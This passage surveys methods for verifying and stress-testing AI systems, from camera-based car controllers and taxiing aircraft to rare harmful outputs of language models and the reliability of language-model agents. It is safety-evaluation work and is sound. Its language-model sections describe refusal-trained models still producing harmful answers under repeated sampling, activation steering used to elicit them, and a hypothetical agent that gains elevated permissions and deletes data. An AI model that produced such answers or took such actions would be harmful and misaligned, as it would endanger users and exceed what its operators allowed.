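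Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) settled all of them in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*. Much of the improvement came from also working backwards from the crash to find the states that could lead to it.

| Camera model | Analysis | Proved safe | Found unsafe | Undecided | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier generator, grey images | Cai and colleagues | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 | 374 |
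| Earlier generator, grey images | Akinwande and colleagues | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 |
| New model, colour images | Akinwande and colleagues | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 |

The analysis covers 238 steps, or 11.9 seconds, which is long enough for the fastest car to stop without using its brakes. Most of the unsafe cells would be unsafe under any controller, not just this network. Full braking in this model slows the car by 7.93 metres per second every second, so a car travelling at 30 metres per second needs about 57 metres to stop. By that calculation, about 32% of the distances and speeds on the grid leave too little room to stop.

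The new colour model has about 29,000 parameters, compared with 3.86 million in the generator it replaces, and it reproduces unseen images more accurately. Almost all of its undecided cells are ones that Akinwande and colleagues had not yet analysed. They also had to use a simpler perception network than the original. In about 10 GPU-hours, they could prove 120 cells safe with the simpler network but only 10 cells with a larger network of the original type, although the larger network estimated distances more than twice as accurately. A developer who needs a proof may therefore have to accept a less accurate network.

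Researchers disagree about whether the camera model should include latent variables. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) removes them because latent variables with no physical meaning force the analysis to cover images that no camera would take. In tests with 96 × 96-pixel images over 20 steps, the resulting bounds on the safety margin were 1.9 to 69 times narrower than with a generator that had latent variables.

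Akinwande and colleagues object that a model with only one image per state leaves out the variation that makes the problem hard. If the same position looks different at noon and at dusk, a proof based on one image covers only one of those conditions. In their model, latent variables represent physical conditions such as lighting, so the proof covers a stated range of them. This approach seems better for outdoor systems, provided the model reproduces those conditions faithfully. They trained the model on simulated images and have no formal guarantee that it matches a real camera.

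*Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (Estornell, Jung and Everett, 2025) calculates how geometric changes in the view can alter the image, instead of relying on a generator.

### Working backwards from the controller

In *Verifying Controllers with Vision-based Perception Using Safe Approximate Abstractions* (2022), Hsieh, Li and colleagues use the controller's code and the vehicle's dynamics, without analysing images or the network, to calculate how large an error in the network's output the system can tolerate in each part of its state space. They measure the error from the network's typical output in that part, which allows for any consistent bias. Then they run the real network on test images and count how often its output is within the tolerance.

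This let them study LaneNet, a lane-detection network that takes 512 × 256-pixel images and contains two 18-layer subnetworks. Calculating the tolerances for 160 parts of the state space took about 20 minutes. In some parts, more than 90% of LaneNet's outputs were within the tolerance. With 300 test images in a part, they could be 90% confident that the true share was no more than 6.2 percentage points below the measured one.

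The results were worst where the car was safest, near the centre of the lane and pointing straight. Hsieh and colleagues had required that the car's tracking error never increase. In the one-dimensional example without wind, that requirement gives

(1 − k)|x| + kε ≤ |x|, or ε ≤ |x|.

A car 0.9 metres from the centre can tolerate an error of 0.9 metres, a car 5 centimetres away can tolerate 5 centimetres, and a perfectly centred car can tolerate none. The scores are therefore low because the condition is stricter than safety requires. A condition that lets the car drift within a safe band would give a more useful tolerance.

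Later work calls such tolerances perception contracts. *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems* (2023) constructs them for a lane-keeping car and a robot that follows crop rows, using a finite set of images. According to *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026), a perception contract has to cover the real network's outputs and keep the whole system safe. Researchers can prove that the system is safe under the contract, but they still use testing to check whether the network's outputs stay within it.

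### Turning a sample of errors into a bound

Conformal methods make that check more precise. They turn a sample of errors into a bound that holds with a stated probability, whatever the shape of the error distribution. Suppose testers measure n errors, and the next error comes from the same source, so that all n + 1 are equally likely to occur in any order. If they rank the errors from smallest to largest, the new one is equally likely to have any of the n + 1 ranks. Ignoring ties, it is no larger than the k-th smallest measured error with probability

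k / (n + 1).

To get a bound that holds with probability at least 1 − α, testers take the kth smallest of n measured errors, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up to a whole number. With 999 errors and α = 0.01, k is 990. If the 990th smallest error is 0.6 metres, the next position estimate has at least a 99% chance of being within 0.6 metres of the true position, which is inside the car's tolerance of 0.7 metres.

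A 1% risk per estimate is too high for a journey with hundreds of estimates. Testers can instead record 999 complete runs and keep only the largest error from each. If the 990th smallest of these is below 0.7 metres, the next run has at least a 99% chance of staying within the tolerance throughout. The proof then shows that the car has at most a 1% chance of leaving its lane during that run.

The conformal guarantee requires the new run to resemble the recorded ones. Even then, the 99% is an average over all conditions, so if 1% of runs take place at night, the bound could fail on every one of them. Testers also need at least 999,999 recorded runs to limit the risk to one in a million, so conformal methods do not avoid the problem of rare failures.

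### Contracts for a taxiing aircraft

Pinto and colleagues tried contracts on a larger problem, an aircraft that taxis by itself from the gate to the runway and stops at marked lines on the way. Separate components choose a route, turn it into a path, follow the path and estimate the aircraft's position. The components' tolerances add up. If the estimated position is within 1 metre of the true position and the controller keeps the estimated position within 2 metres of the path, the aircraft is within 3 metres of the path.

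Because the number of stops varies between routes, Pinto and colleagues first proved the result for a route with no intermediate stops, then proved that adding one more stop preserves it. Their proofs did not cover the processing of camera images. They could require a component to report the distance from the centre line, but they could not specify precisely how to convert images into distances. A trained network would satisfy its contract only with some probability, and they found no adequate tools for reasoning about such contracts.

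They identified five other gaps. They had written separate models for the order of events and for the data that components exchange, and had no formal way to combine the two. Even their simplified system took a lot of work to model, partly because there were no libraries of definitions for things like routes and paths. The output of proof tools was hard to relate to the original requirements, so engineers could not easily see what to change. There was no general theory of contracts that take other contracts as inputs, which would help with missions that repeat a manoeuvre any number of times. The field also lacked standard designs that could be extended to meet new requirements. If the aircraft also had to avoid unexpected obstacles, for example, almost every component might need a new contract.

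### When a contract is broken

When a contract is broken, it gives engineers no estimate of the risk. Suppose one position estimate in 10,000 is wrong by 0.8 metres instead of 0.7. The proof no longer applies, but the car is still very unlikely to leave its lane. If it is centred when the error occurs, it moves at most 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.5 metres. It is in danger only if it is already near the edge and the error and the wind both push it outwards. Engineers could estimate how often that happens with a Markov chain, but not with the contract.

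The TaxiNet network sometimes mistakes a right heading for a left one. Any contract that forbids this error would fail immediately, even though the aircraft often recovers from it.

One reply is to make the contracts probabilistic. Pinto and colleagues suggest stating one probability that the network satisfies its contract in tested conditions and another, usually lower, for untested conditions. If these are 99% and 80% per run, and 5% of runs take place in untested conditions, the contract holds in about 98% of runs (0.95 × 0.99 + 0.05 × 0.80). The 80% is the weak point because nobody has tested those conditions. The method of Peper and colleagues can partly fill this gap with data from the new environment.

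Another reply is to check the assumptions while the system is running and switch to a safe fallback if one fails. A monitor can compare each estimate of the car's position with a prediction from the previous estimate, though it cannot measure the error directly because it does not have the true position. The prediction is (1 − k) times the previous estimate, which is what the new estimate would be without wind or errors. The new estimate differs from the prediction by the push from the wind plus the change in the error, so the difference cannot exceed 0.1 + 0.7 + 0.7 = 1.5 metres while the contract holds. A larger difference proves that the contract is broken.

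This monitor would catch a sudden jump but miss a steady error. If every estimate were 0.8 metres too low and the wind always pushed the car to the right, the car would drift towards a position 1 metre from the centre, which is outside its lane. The difference would never exceed 0.1 metres, so the alarm would not sound. The car needs an independent source of information, such as satellite positioning, to detect such an error.

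Monitors have worked on physical robots. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026), a workshop report, describes a robotic arm for grasping space debris, with 20 formal requirements. Monitors detected faults that researchers deliberately introduced. The tests also showed that the physical hardware could not meet some requirements that had seemed satisfied in simulation. The report also describes an underwater vehicle that follows pipes and cables and recomputes its reachable states during the mission to allow for uncertainty about its surroundings.

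## The case for sampling failures in simulation

A proof needs a precise description of every component, and nobody has one for a camera feeding a large neural network. Some researchers therefore treat the whole system as a black box and judge it only by how it responds to inputs. They run the real software many times in a simulated world and count the failures. Serious failures are rare in simulation too, so most of the method consists of making them more frequent and then correcting the estimated failure rate to account for that.

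Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, want independent testers to assess autonomous cars this way before companies deploy them in large numbers. Outside testers can't inspect how a company's neural networks reach their decisions, but black-box tests don't require that. The paper also cites a finding that over 90% of autonomous vehicles' crashes involved no unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand. If that is right, testers who concentrate on unusual situations will miss much of the risk, so they need to sample ordinary traffic too.

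### How many runs an estimate needs

Statistical model checking estimates the probability that a system satisfies a precisely stated property from a sample of runs. Let p be the true probability of failure and p̂ the share of n independent runs that fail. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that the two differ by ε or more:

P(|p̂ − p| ≥ ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²).

To keep that chance at or below α, set the right-hand side equal to α and solve for n:

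n = ln(2/α) / (2ε²).

For an error of at most 0.01 at 95% confidence, this gives 3.689 / 0.0002, or 18,445 runs after rounding up. The same number applies to a thermostat and a robot taxi, because the formula doesn't depend on the system. It is also conservative, since the usual normal approximation requires only 9,604 runs even at p = 0.5, where results vary most.

An error of 0.01 is useless if the true probability of failure, p, is one in a million. A tester who makes 18,445 runs has a 98% chance of seeing no failures, and can then report only that p is probably below 1%, which is 10,000 times the true value. For rare failures, the error has to be small relative to p. The relative standard error, which is the standard error divided by p, is about 1/√(np) when p is small and n is the number of runs. Reducing it to 10% takes about 100 failures, close to the 96 deaths in Kalra and Paddock's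 calculation. If p is one in a million, that means 100 million runs. If each run took a minute, a thousand computers would need 69 days.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, give the corresponding figure for a one-in-a-billion event as 100 billion runs.

### Making failures common and correcting for it

Importance sampling reduces these numbers by drawing situations from a distribution in which failures are more common. Let p(x) be the probability of situation x in real use, and let h(x) be 1 if the system fails in it and 0 otherwise. The failure probability μ is the sum of p(x)h(x) over all situations. Multiplying and dividing by another distribution q(x) leaves it unchanged:

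μ = Σ p(x)h(x) = Σ q(x) · [p(x)/q(x)] · h(x).

The tester can therefore draw situations from q and count each failure as p(x)/q(x) instead of 1. If a situation is 5,000 times as likely under q as under p, a failure there counts as 1/5,000 of a failure.

In an invented example, another vehicle cuts in sharply in one run out of 10,000, and the car under test crashes in 1% of those runs, so μ is one in a million. The tester puts a sharp cut-in into half of all runs, so each crash has a weight of 0.0001 / 0.5 = 0.0002. In 20,000 runs there are about 10,000 cut-ins and 100 crashes. The estimate is 100 × 0.0002 / 20,000, or one in a million, with a relative standard error of about 10%. Ordinary sampling would need 5,000 times as many runs for the same precision.

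Suppose the car has a second weakness that the tester doesn't know about. In one run out of 100,000, a pedestrian steps out from behind a van, and the car hits the pedestrian 30% of the time. This adds three in a million to the true failure probability, bringing it to four in a million. The tester has devoted half the simulated runs to cut-ins, so pedestrians step out half as often as they otherwise would. In 20,000 runs, the expected number of pedestrian crashes is 0.03. About 97% of the time, the tester sees none and reports one in a million, a quarter of the true figure. The other 3% of the time, a pedestrian crash occurs, gets a weight of 2, and raises the estimate to about 100 in a million. The estimates would average four in a million over many repeats of the test, but hardly any of them would be close to that.

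Nothing in the usual result would warn the tester. All 100 crashes have the same weight, and the calculated standard error is still 10%. A formula from Yang and colleagues shows what is missing. If r is the share of runs that fail under q, then with N runs

(relative standard error)² = [(1 − r) + D] / (rN),

where D measures how unevenly q has raised the probabilities of the different failures. With cut-ins alone, D is zero. The pedestrian raises it to about 1,875, and the true relative standard error is above 400%. To bring it down to 10%, the tester would need about 37.5 million runs from the skewed simulator, compared with 25 million from an ordinary one. But D depends mostly on the failures that the sample is least likely to contain, so the sample can't be trusted to reveal it. If q left out pedestrians altogether, no number of runs would correct the estimate.

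The best possible q would produce only failures, in the same proportions as they occur in real use. Every failure would then have weight μ, so a single run would give μ exactly. But the tester would already have to know μ to construct that distribution.

*Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) describes another method, subset simulation, which approaches the failure in stages and is closely related to multilevel splitting. The tester picks a score that shows how near a run came to failing, such as the smallest gap between two cars. After a first batch of runs, the tester keeps the 10% with the smallest gaps, varies those slightly to make new runs, and repeats the process. Six stages, each with a probability of one in ten, together reach a failure with a probability of one in a million. If the runs within a stage were independent, 5,400 per stage, or 32,400 in all, would give a relative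 standard error of 10%. In practice the tester needs more, because many runs are variations on the same few earlier ones and resemble one another. The method also depends on near misses, and there are none in earlier runs when a car overlooks one rare kind of obstacle and hits it at full speed.

### From a simulated highway to a commercial truck

*Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues, 2018) applied importance sampling to a complete driving system, including its learned perception and control. In a highway scenario, this method estimated the accident probability 2 to 20 times faster than ordinary sampling. In 2023, Shuo Feng, Henry Liu and colleagues published *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* in *Nature*.

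Four researchers from that paper also worked on the 2026 proposal for independent testing, which has two parts. The first resembles a driving test, with set situations of varying difficulty that the car passes or fails. For the second, Liu and colleagues simulate traffic from records of human driving, make the surrounding vehicles behave dangerously more often, and reweight the results to get a crash rate.

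Only the second part, which simulates continuous traffic, can measure how often a car's own driving puts it in danger. A set test of cut-ins begins when the other vehicle cuts in, so it can't measure whether a car suffers fewer cut-ins by staying out of blind spots. In continuous traffic, that caution lowers the crash rate. Testers can also count the crashes a car causes among other vehicles, for example when it brakes hard and the vehicles behind it collide. *Part I* sets out the method, and a companion paper applies it to an open-source driving system.

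*Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports the first use of two learning-based search methods, Adaptive Stress Testing and Diffusion-based Failure Sampling, on a commercial self-driving truck system. Researchers had previously tried them only on simpler academic planners. Both methods found failures where ordinary random sampling found none. The researchers then used principal component analysis, which finds the main patterns in a large set of measurements, to identify typical sensor faults that they could reproduce in other driving scenarios.

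That is valuable to the engineers who have to fix the truck, but a collection of failures doesn't show how often the truck would fail on the road. Betschinske and colleagues point out that when testers deliberately depart from normal driving, their estimates may be unrepresentative until they correct the bias. Public comparisons often skip this correction. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* criticises the Carla Leaderboard, a ranking of driving software in a simulator, for adding up failures from different types of test without explaining how the mix relates to real traffic. It also describes a set of results in which only 4 scenarios were distinct, while the other 48 differed only in objects that didn't affect how the car drove.

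### Joining short simulations

Long routes are slow to simulate, and testers normally have to start again for each new route. Pomalapally and colleagues instead simulate short pieces of road separately and combine the results statistically. Their method is a sampling counterpart to the scenario summaries that Watson and colleagues calculated from Markov chains.

When segments of a route are simulated separately, the starting states in one segment may not match the states in which cars leave the segment before it. Suppose half the simulated runs through an intersection start slowly and fail 2% of the time, and half start fast and fail 10% of the time, for an average of 6%. If 90% of cars leave the preceding straight at high speed, the fast runs should count for 0.9 / 0.5 = 1.8 each and the slow ones for 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2. The failure probability is then 0.5 × 0.10 × 1.8 + 0.5 × 0.02 × 0.2 =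 9.2%. This is importance sampling again, applied to starting states. Pomalapally and colleagues estimate the distributions of starting and exit states by smoothing over the states they observed. They also carry over any history the property depends on, such as whether the car has already nearly stopped once when a rule forbids more than one near-stop.

They tested a neural driving controller in the MetaDrive simulator on a straight, an intersection, a roundabout and a curve, with 1,000 runs on each. They built seven routes from these road segments and checked four properties on each route, giving 28 route-property pairs. For comparison, they also simulated each whole route 1,000 times. The table shows four of the pairs.

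| Route | Property | Whole route | Joined pieces | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight, intersection | Never slow for more than three steps in a row | 0.675 | 0.707 | +0.032 |
| Curve, intersection, straight, intersection, curve | Never slow for more than three steps in a row | 0.382 | 0.382 | 0.000 |
| Straight, then one of the other three at random | Goes fast, then slow, then fast | 0.013 | 0.042 | +0.029 |
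| Straight, then the other three in random order | Steers hard for three steps in a row | 0.310 | 0.426 | +0.116 |

The average absolute difference across all 28 pairs was 0.039, and 20 pairs differed by less than 0.05. Two sets of 1,000 whole-route runs would differ by chance by about 0.018 on average at most, so some of the gap probably comes from joining the separate simulations. The largest difference, 0.1162 in the last row, comes from mismatched starting states. Reweighting can correct a mismatch only if the separate simulations included enough starts like those on the whole route, so Pomalapally and colleagues advise varying the initial speeds and headings widely.

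The third row is more worrying for rare events because the joined estimate is more than three times the direct one, even though the absolute difference is small. None of the 28 pairs tests the method at probabilities near one in a million.

The joined method's advantage is speed. With 15 minutes of simulation for each piece, it collected 14.6 times as many runs on average as direct simulation did in 15 minutes. Its estimates differed from its own 1,000-run results by 0.029 on average, compared with 0.039 for direct simulation. When the four pieces shared a single 15 minutes, the average difference was 0.038 for the joined method and 0.039 for direct simulation. The joined method therefore saves time by reusing the same short runs for many routes, and it offers little benefit to someone who cares about only one route.

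### Rare answers from language models

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, usually picking each one at random from probabilities it calculates. It may therefore answer the same question harmlessly thousands of times and then give a harmful answer. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five models trained to refuse them. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when it always chose the most likely next token, but it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them when 10,000 answers to each request were randomly sampled.

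Importance sampling suits this problem in one respect, because testers who have the model can calculate the probability of an answer, p(x), exactly by multiplying its tokens' probabilities, whereas a driving simulator only approximates real traffic. But the weights are products too, so small differences between two models can compound. If their token probabilities differ by a factor of 1.2 at each of 50 tokens, always in the same direction, the weight differs from 1 by a factor of about 9,100.

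Angell and colleagues construct q by adding a fixed vector to the model's internal activations, which makes it more likely to give harmful answers. To avoid extreme weights, they blend this altered model with the original, or switch back to the original after the first few tokens. With 10 to 20 times fewer samples, they matched the estimates from 10,000 ordinary samples. That comparison can only check probabilities down to about one in 10,000, so it can't check their estimate of 5 in a trillion for one request. A second language model classifies which answers are harmful, and its errors affect the estimates.

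Yang and colleagues tested their method on events with probabilities as low as one in a billion, choosing events whose true probability they could calculate another way. Most of the events were the appearance of a particular word. At every step, the model outputs the probability that this word comes next. Adding up these probabilities until the word first appears gives an accurate reference, even if the word never appears. To construct q, they retrain a copy of the model to favour the event and penalise it for moving too far from the original.

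The tests covered 319 events on two models, GPT-2 Small (about 120 million parameters) and Gemma-2 (about 2.6 billion). For GPT-2 events with probabilities between one in 100 million and one in 10 million, in texts of 50 tokens, about 1,100 samples were enough to estimate the probability within a factor of ten 95% of the time, compared with 92 million for ordinary sampling. The next table includes the compute used for retraining and covers events in which three chosen words appear in order. A value below 1 in the last column means that ordinary sampling took less compute.

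| Probability of the event | Ordinary samples | Importance samples | Saving in computing, with retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6 in 1,000 | 1,156 | 96 | 0.017 times |
| 1.0 in 10,000 | 28,999 | 256 | 0.42 times |
| 3.0 in 100,000 | 99,215 | 256 | 1.4 times |
| 1.3 in a million | 2,402,465 | 1,152 | 35 times |

When the three words could appear in any order, the best saving fell to a factor of 11, because q had to cover more ways for the event to happen. Real failures can happen in even more ways. Yang and colleagues suggest that for an agent that gains elevated permissions and then deletes data, the retraining could target the delete command alone, since the failure can't happen without it. They warn that if the training signal misses an important route to the failure, the penalty can't bring it back, which is the same problem as in the example of the pedestrian behind the van.

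### When nobody can find an example

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) compared four methods for estimating how often a random input makes a model choose a particular next token. The model always picks the most likely token, so the randomness is only in the input. They tested the methods on models with one, two and four layers, for probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, and allowed each method about 65,000 runs of the model.

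Two of the methods use importance sampling. The simpler one treats each position separately and samples input tokens more often if they tend to raise the target token's score. The other takes a random walk through complete inputs, so it can also find combinations of tokens that raise the score. The random walk did better on the larger models, and the simpler method did better on the smaller ones.

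Both estimators have to find inputs that trigger the output, which may be impossible. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash. Nobody can find an input that produces a chosen hash, yet the hash's probability is easy to estimate by treating the outputs as random. Their other two estimators therefore extrapolate from the model's internal numbers. The cruder one fits a bell curve to the gap between the target token's score and the highest score, and it barely beat guessing a constant. The other splits each set of activations into two uncorrelated parts and recombines parts from different inputs, so 65,000 inputs yield about 4.3 billion artificial combinations. It assumes that the parts are independent, but parts can be uncorrelated without being independent.

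Wu and Hilton found that both importance-sampling methods beat both kinds of extrapolation, but they compared the methods after adjusting each one's estimates using the true probabilities, partly because many estimates were zero. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that nobody would have those true values in practice. They evaluated the unadjusted estimates on the same test and added a multilevel splitting method that works on activations and uses the target token's margin over its nearest rival as its score.

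Importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens. Recombination tended to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens, while splitting's estimates were closer to the truth on average but varied more. Recombination is the better of the two if underestimates are much worse than overestimates. The reference values for the rarest tokens are rough, because they come from about 4.3 billion random inputs, in which a one-in-a-billion output appears only about four times.

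### Forecasting the worst query

An estimate for one question is weak evidence about a service that answers billions. Angell and colleagues had another model reword the harmful requests without trying to trick the system, and in one case the estimated probability of a harmful answer rose from about one in a million to 19%.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use a small test to forecast how likely the worst query in a much larger deployment is to produce an unwanted behaviour. They measure this probability, p, for each test query and convert it to a score, −ln(−ln p). Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests that the highest scores rise in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of queries. They fit that line to the ten highest scores and extend it.

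Suppose that, on the line, −ln p is 10 for the worst query in 100 and 8 for the worst in 1,000. Each tenfold increase in queries then multiplies −ln p by 0.8. For the worst query in 100,000, −ln p is 8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 5.12, so p is about 0.6%, compared with 0.03% for the worst in 1,000.

Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous substances, with 100 to 1,000 test queries and deployments of 10,000 to 90,000. Their forecasts of the worst query's probability were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. Forecasts from a simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, were too low 72% of the time. Most of these tests measured the probability of one exact sentence, which takes little compute to calculate. In a smaller experiment, they sampled complete answers and counted any that contained a telltale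 keyword, and the forecasts were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average.

The longest forecasts that Jones and colleagues checked covered a thousandfold increase in queries. Going from 1,000 test queries to a billion would be a millionfold increase, twice as far on a logarithmic scale. They expect the line to hold because the extra distance on the graph is modest. But the line is fitted to ten points from one test set, and they acknowledge that such a set may be too small to show how the extremes behave. They also assume that the deployed model gets the same kinds of query as the test, although people who want harmful answers can change their requests when the first ones fail.

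## The case for modelling language-model agents from their recorded steps

A language model can answer one question thousands of times at little cost. An agent built on the same model is harder to test repeatedly, because it plans a task, calls tools such as a search engine or a code editor, reads the results, and retries when something goes wrong. METR, a non-profit that measures the abilities of AI systems, runs an agent about 1,000 times to evaluate it. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, this typically takes at least one to two weeks.

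Test results for an agent apply to one model with one set of tools and limits. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) gives the example of a company that launches a refund agent with a 72% success rate on test tasks. The company then wants to know how the agent would perform with a higher step limit or a second search tool to fall back on. Testing every combination would take too long, so some researchers fit a model to the logs of earlier runs and use it to calculate the answer.

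### A constant chance of failure

The simplest model gives an agent the same chance ε of a fatal mistake at every step. The agent then completes a task of T steps with probability

(1 − ε)ᵀ.

An agent with a 1% chance of making a fatal mistake at each step (ε = 0.01) completes 90% of ten-step tasks, 61% of 50-step tasks and 37% of 100-step tasks. Its chance of success halves with every 69 additional steps. To complete 90% of 100-step tasks, it could make a fatal mistake only about once in 1,000 steps.

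Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied this idea to METR's data on 170 tasks, mostly in software and AI research. METR measures a task's length by how long a skilled person needs for it, and an agent's 50% time horizon is the length at which it succeeds half the time. Suppose an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute of human work. Its success rate on a task of length t is then

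2^(−t/h),

where the half-life h is the 50% time horizon. Doubling the length of a task squares the probability of success.

For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best agent in that data, h was 59 minutes. The formula predicts that it would complete 80% of 19-minute tasks and 99% of 51-second tasks. METR estimated its 80% horizon at 15 minutes. Ord suggested that long tasks consist of many subtasks that must all succeed, and that agents are poor at recovering from mistakes.

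People did better on long tasks than a constant failure rate predicts. They succeeded about half the time on 1.5-hour tasks, which implies 6% on 12-hour tasks, but their success rate on those was above 20%.

### A failure rate that falls with length

Hamilton (2026) reanalysed the data with a Weibull curve, which lets the failure rate change as a task gets longer. In terms of the half-life, the success rate becomes

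2^(−(t/h)^k).

The failure rate is constant if k is 1 and falls as the task goes on if k is below 1. Hamilton's estimates of k were below 1 for every agent, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones, and about 0.37 for people. Ord accepted this result in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026) and stopped assuming a constant rate.

The difference matters most for tasks much shorter or longer than the 50% horizon. The table shows the formula's results for an agent or person with a 50% horizon of one hour.

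| Value of k | Length for 99% success | Length for 80% success | Success on a four-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (constant rate) | 52 seconds | 19 minutes | 6% |
| 0.6 (typical agent, by Ord's reading) | 3 seconds | 9 minutes | 20% |
| 0.37 (people) | 0.04 seconds | 3 minutes | 31% |

No task takes a person 0.04 seconds, so the Weibull curve is unreliable for tasks that short. METR's S-shaped curve fits about equally well, with each curve favoured for seven models in Hamilton's comparison. But Ord notes that the 99% horizon is a twentieth as long on the Weibull curve as on METR's. Hamilton estimates that it would take more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks to distinguish the two curves where failures are as rare as one in 10,000.

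Even the 50% horizon depends on the choice of curve. When METR (2026) changed all of Claude Opus 4.6's failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes to successes, the model's estimated 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, although its results had improved. The failures on short tasks had made the fitted curve shallower, so removing them made it drop more steeply on long tasks.

A falling failure rate also doesn't prove that agents become more dependable as a run goes on. Suppose an agent has a half-life of eight hours on half its tasks and 30 minutes on the rest. It succeeds on 58% of one-hour tasks and 45% of two-hour tasks. A single constant rate that matched the one-hour result would predict only 34% for the two-hour tasks, so the failure rate appears to fall even though it is constant within each group. Ord had raised the same possibility for the human results, which combine people of different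 ability.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents new measurements that METR published in November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that models including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week. If that means a 50% horizon of 40 hours, the 99% horizon would be 35 minutes with a constant failure rate and about 2 minutes with k = 0.6.

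### From recorded steps to a Markov chain

Time horizons depend on whether each run succeeded, not on where failed runs went wrong. In April 2026, *Measuring the Unmeasurable* introduced TraceToChain, a method that uses the individual steps in each run. It describes each step by features such as the type of tool, any error code, and whether the agent was retrying. A clustering program groups similar steps into states, such as planning or reading an error message. TraceToChain then counts how often the agent moves from each state to each of the other states, to success, and to failure.

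The result is an absorbing Markov chain, meaning that every run eventually enters a final state and stays there. Take an invented agent with two working states:

| From | To normal work | To handling an error | To success | To failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal work | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| Handling an error | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 |

The first two columns of numbers form the matrix Q. The matrix (I − Q)⁻¹, which Cheung used for programs built from modules, gives the expected number of steps the agent spends in each state before the run ends. I − Q has the rows (0.3, −0.1) and (−0.6, 0.8), and its determinant is 0.3 × 0.8 − 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.18. The first row of the inverse is therefore (0.8 / 0.18, 0.1 / 0.18), or about (4.44, 0.56).

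An agent that starts in normal work spends an average of 4.44 steps there and 0.56 steps handling errors. Only normal work leads directly to success, with probability 0.18 at each step, so the probability of eventual success is 4.44 × 0.18 ≈ 0.80.

The same chain can answer the company's question about step limits. If r is the column of success probabilities, the chance of success within d steps is the entry for the starting state in

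(I − Qᵈ)(I − Q)⁻¹r.

For this agent, it is 0.547 within 5 steps, 0.717 within 10 and 0.791 within 20. Raising the limit beyond 20 would therefore gain less than one percentage point.

Suppose a fallback tool cuts the chance of failing while handling an error from 0.20 to 0.10, and the agent returns to normal work instead. Multiplying the 0.56 expected steps in the error-handling state by the 0.10 change and by the 0.80 chance of success after returning to normal work gives an estimated gain of 0.044. Solving the new chain exactly gives a 0.847 chance of success, a gain of 0.047. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* recommends using such estimates to choose which changes to test, since a new tool may also alter the agent's behaviour elsewhere.

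### Checking the chain

TraceToChain accepts a fitted chain only if it passes two checks. The first compares the number of steps that successful runs took with the number the chain predicts. The second tests whether the previous state helps predict the next one once the current state is known. If it does, the simple chain is inadequate because it ignores the agent's history.

The method also gives intervals for the probabilities it estimates, and these intervals can be wide for states that rarely occur. In one example, the estimated chance of succeeding directly from a retry was 3.4%, with a 95% interval from 0.4% to 9.2%.

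For the main test, the researchers imitated seven agent designs, including ReAct, in which a model alternates between reasoning and using tools. They generated 400 runs for each design, fitted a chain to half and compared its predictions with the other half. All seven chains passed the check on success times. At every step limit up to 50, the predicted success rate was within 0.053 of the observed one, and the median of the seven chains' largest errors was 0.048. Sampling noise could explain much of the difference, because a measured rate near one half has a standard error of about 0.035 with 200 test runs.

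However, the researchers generated these runs from known Markov chains and added noise to the features, so the central assumption was true by construction. The test shows that TraceToChain can recover a chain when one exists, but not that real agents behave like one. The researchers had yet to test it on raw runs from SWE-bench, where agents fix problems in real software, and τ-bench, where they serve simulated customers, because doing so requires consistent descriptions of the agents' steps.

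### One success or every success

Benchmarks that repeat each task summarise the results in two very different ways. Pass@k is the probability of at least one success in k attempts, and pass^k is the probability that all k attempts succeed. If every attempt independently succeeds with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ and pass^k = pᵏ.

The agent in the two-state example, with p = 0.80, has a pass@5 of 0.9997 and a pass^5 of 0.328. Pass@k suits a programmer who can run several attempts through reliable checks and keep one that works. Pass^k is the better measure for a refund agent, because each customer depends on a single attempt.

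The formulas mislead if p is an average over tasks of different difficulty. Suppose an agent succeeds on half its tasks with probability 0.95 and on the other half with probability 0.45. The average is 0.70, which suggests a pass^5 of 0.70⁵ = 0.168. The correct value is

(0.95⁵ + 0.45⁵) / 2 = 0.396.

Almost all of that comes from the easier tasks, since the agent completes a harder task five times in a row less than 2% of the time. The average also overstates pass@5. It implies that all five attempts fail on 0.24% of tasks, but the true figure is 2.5%.

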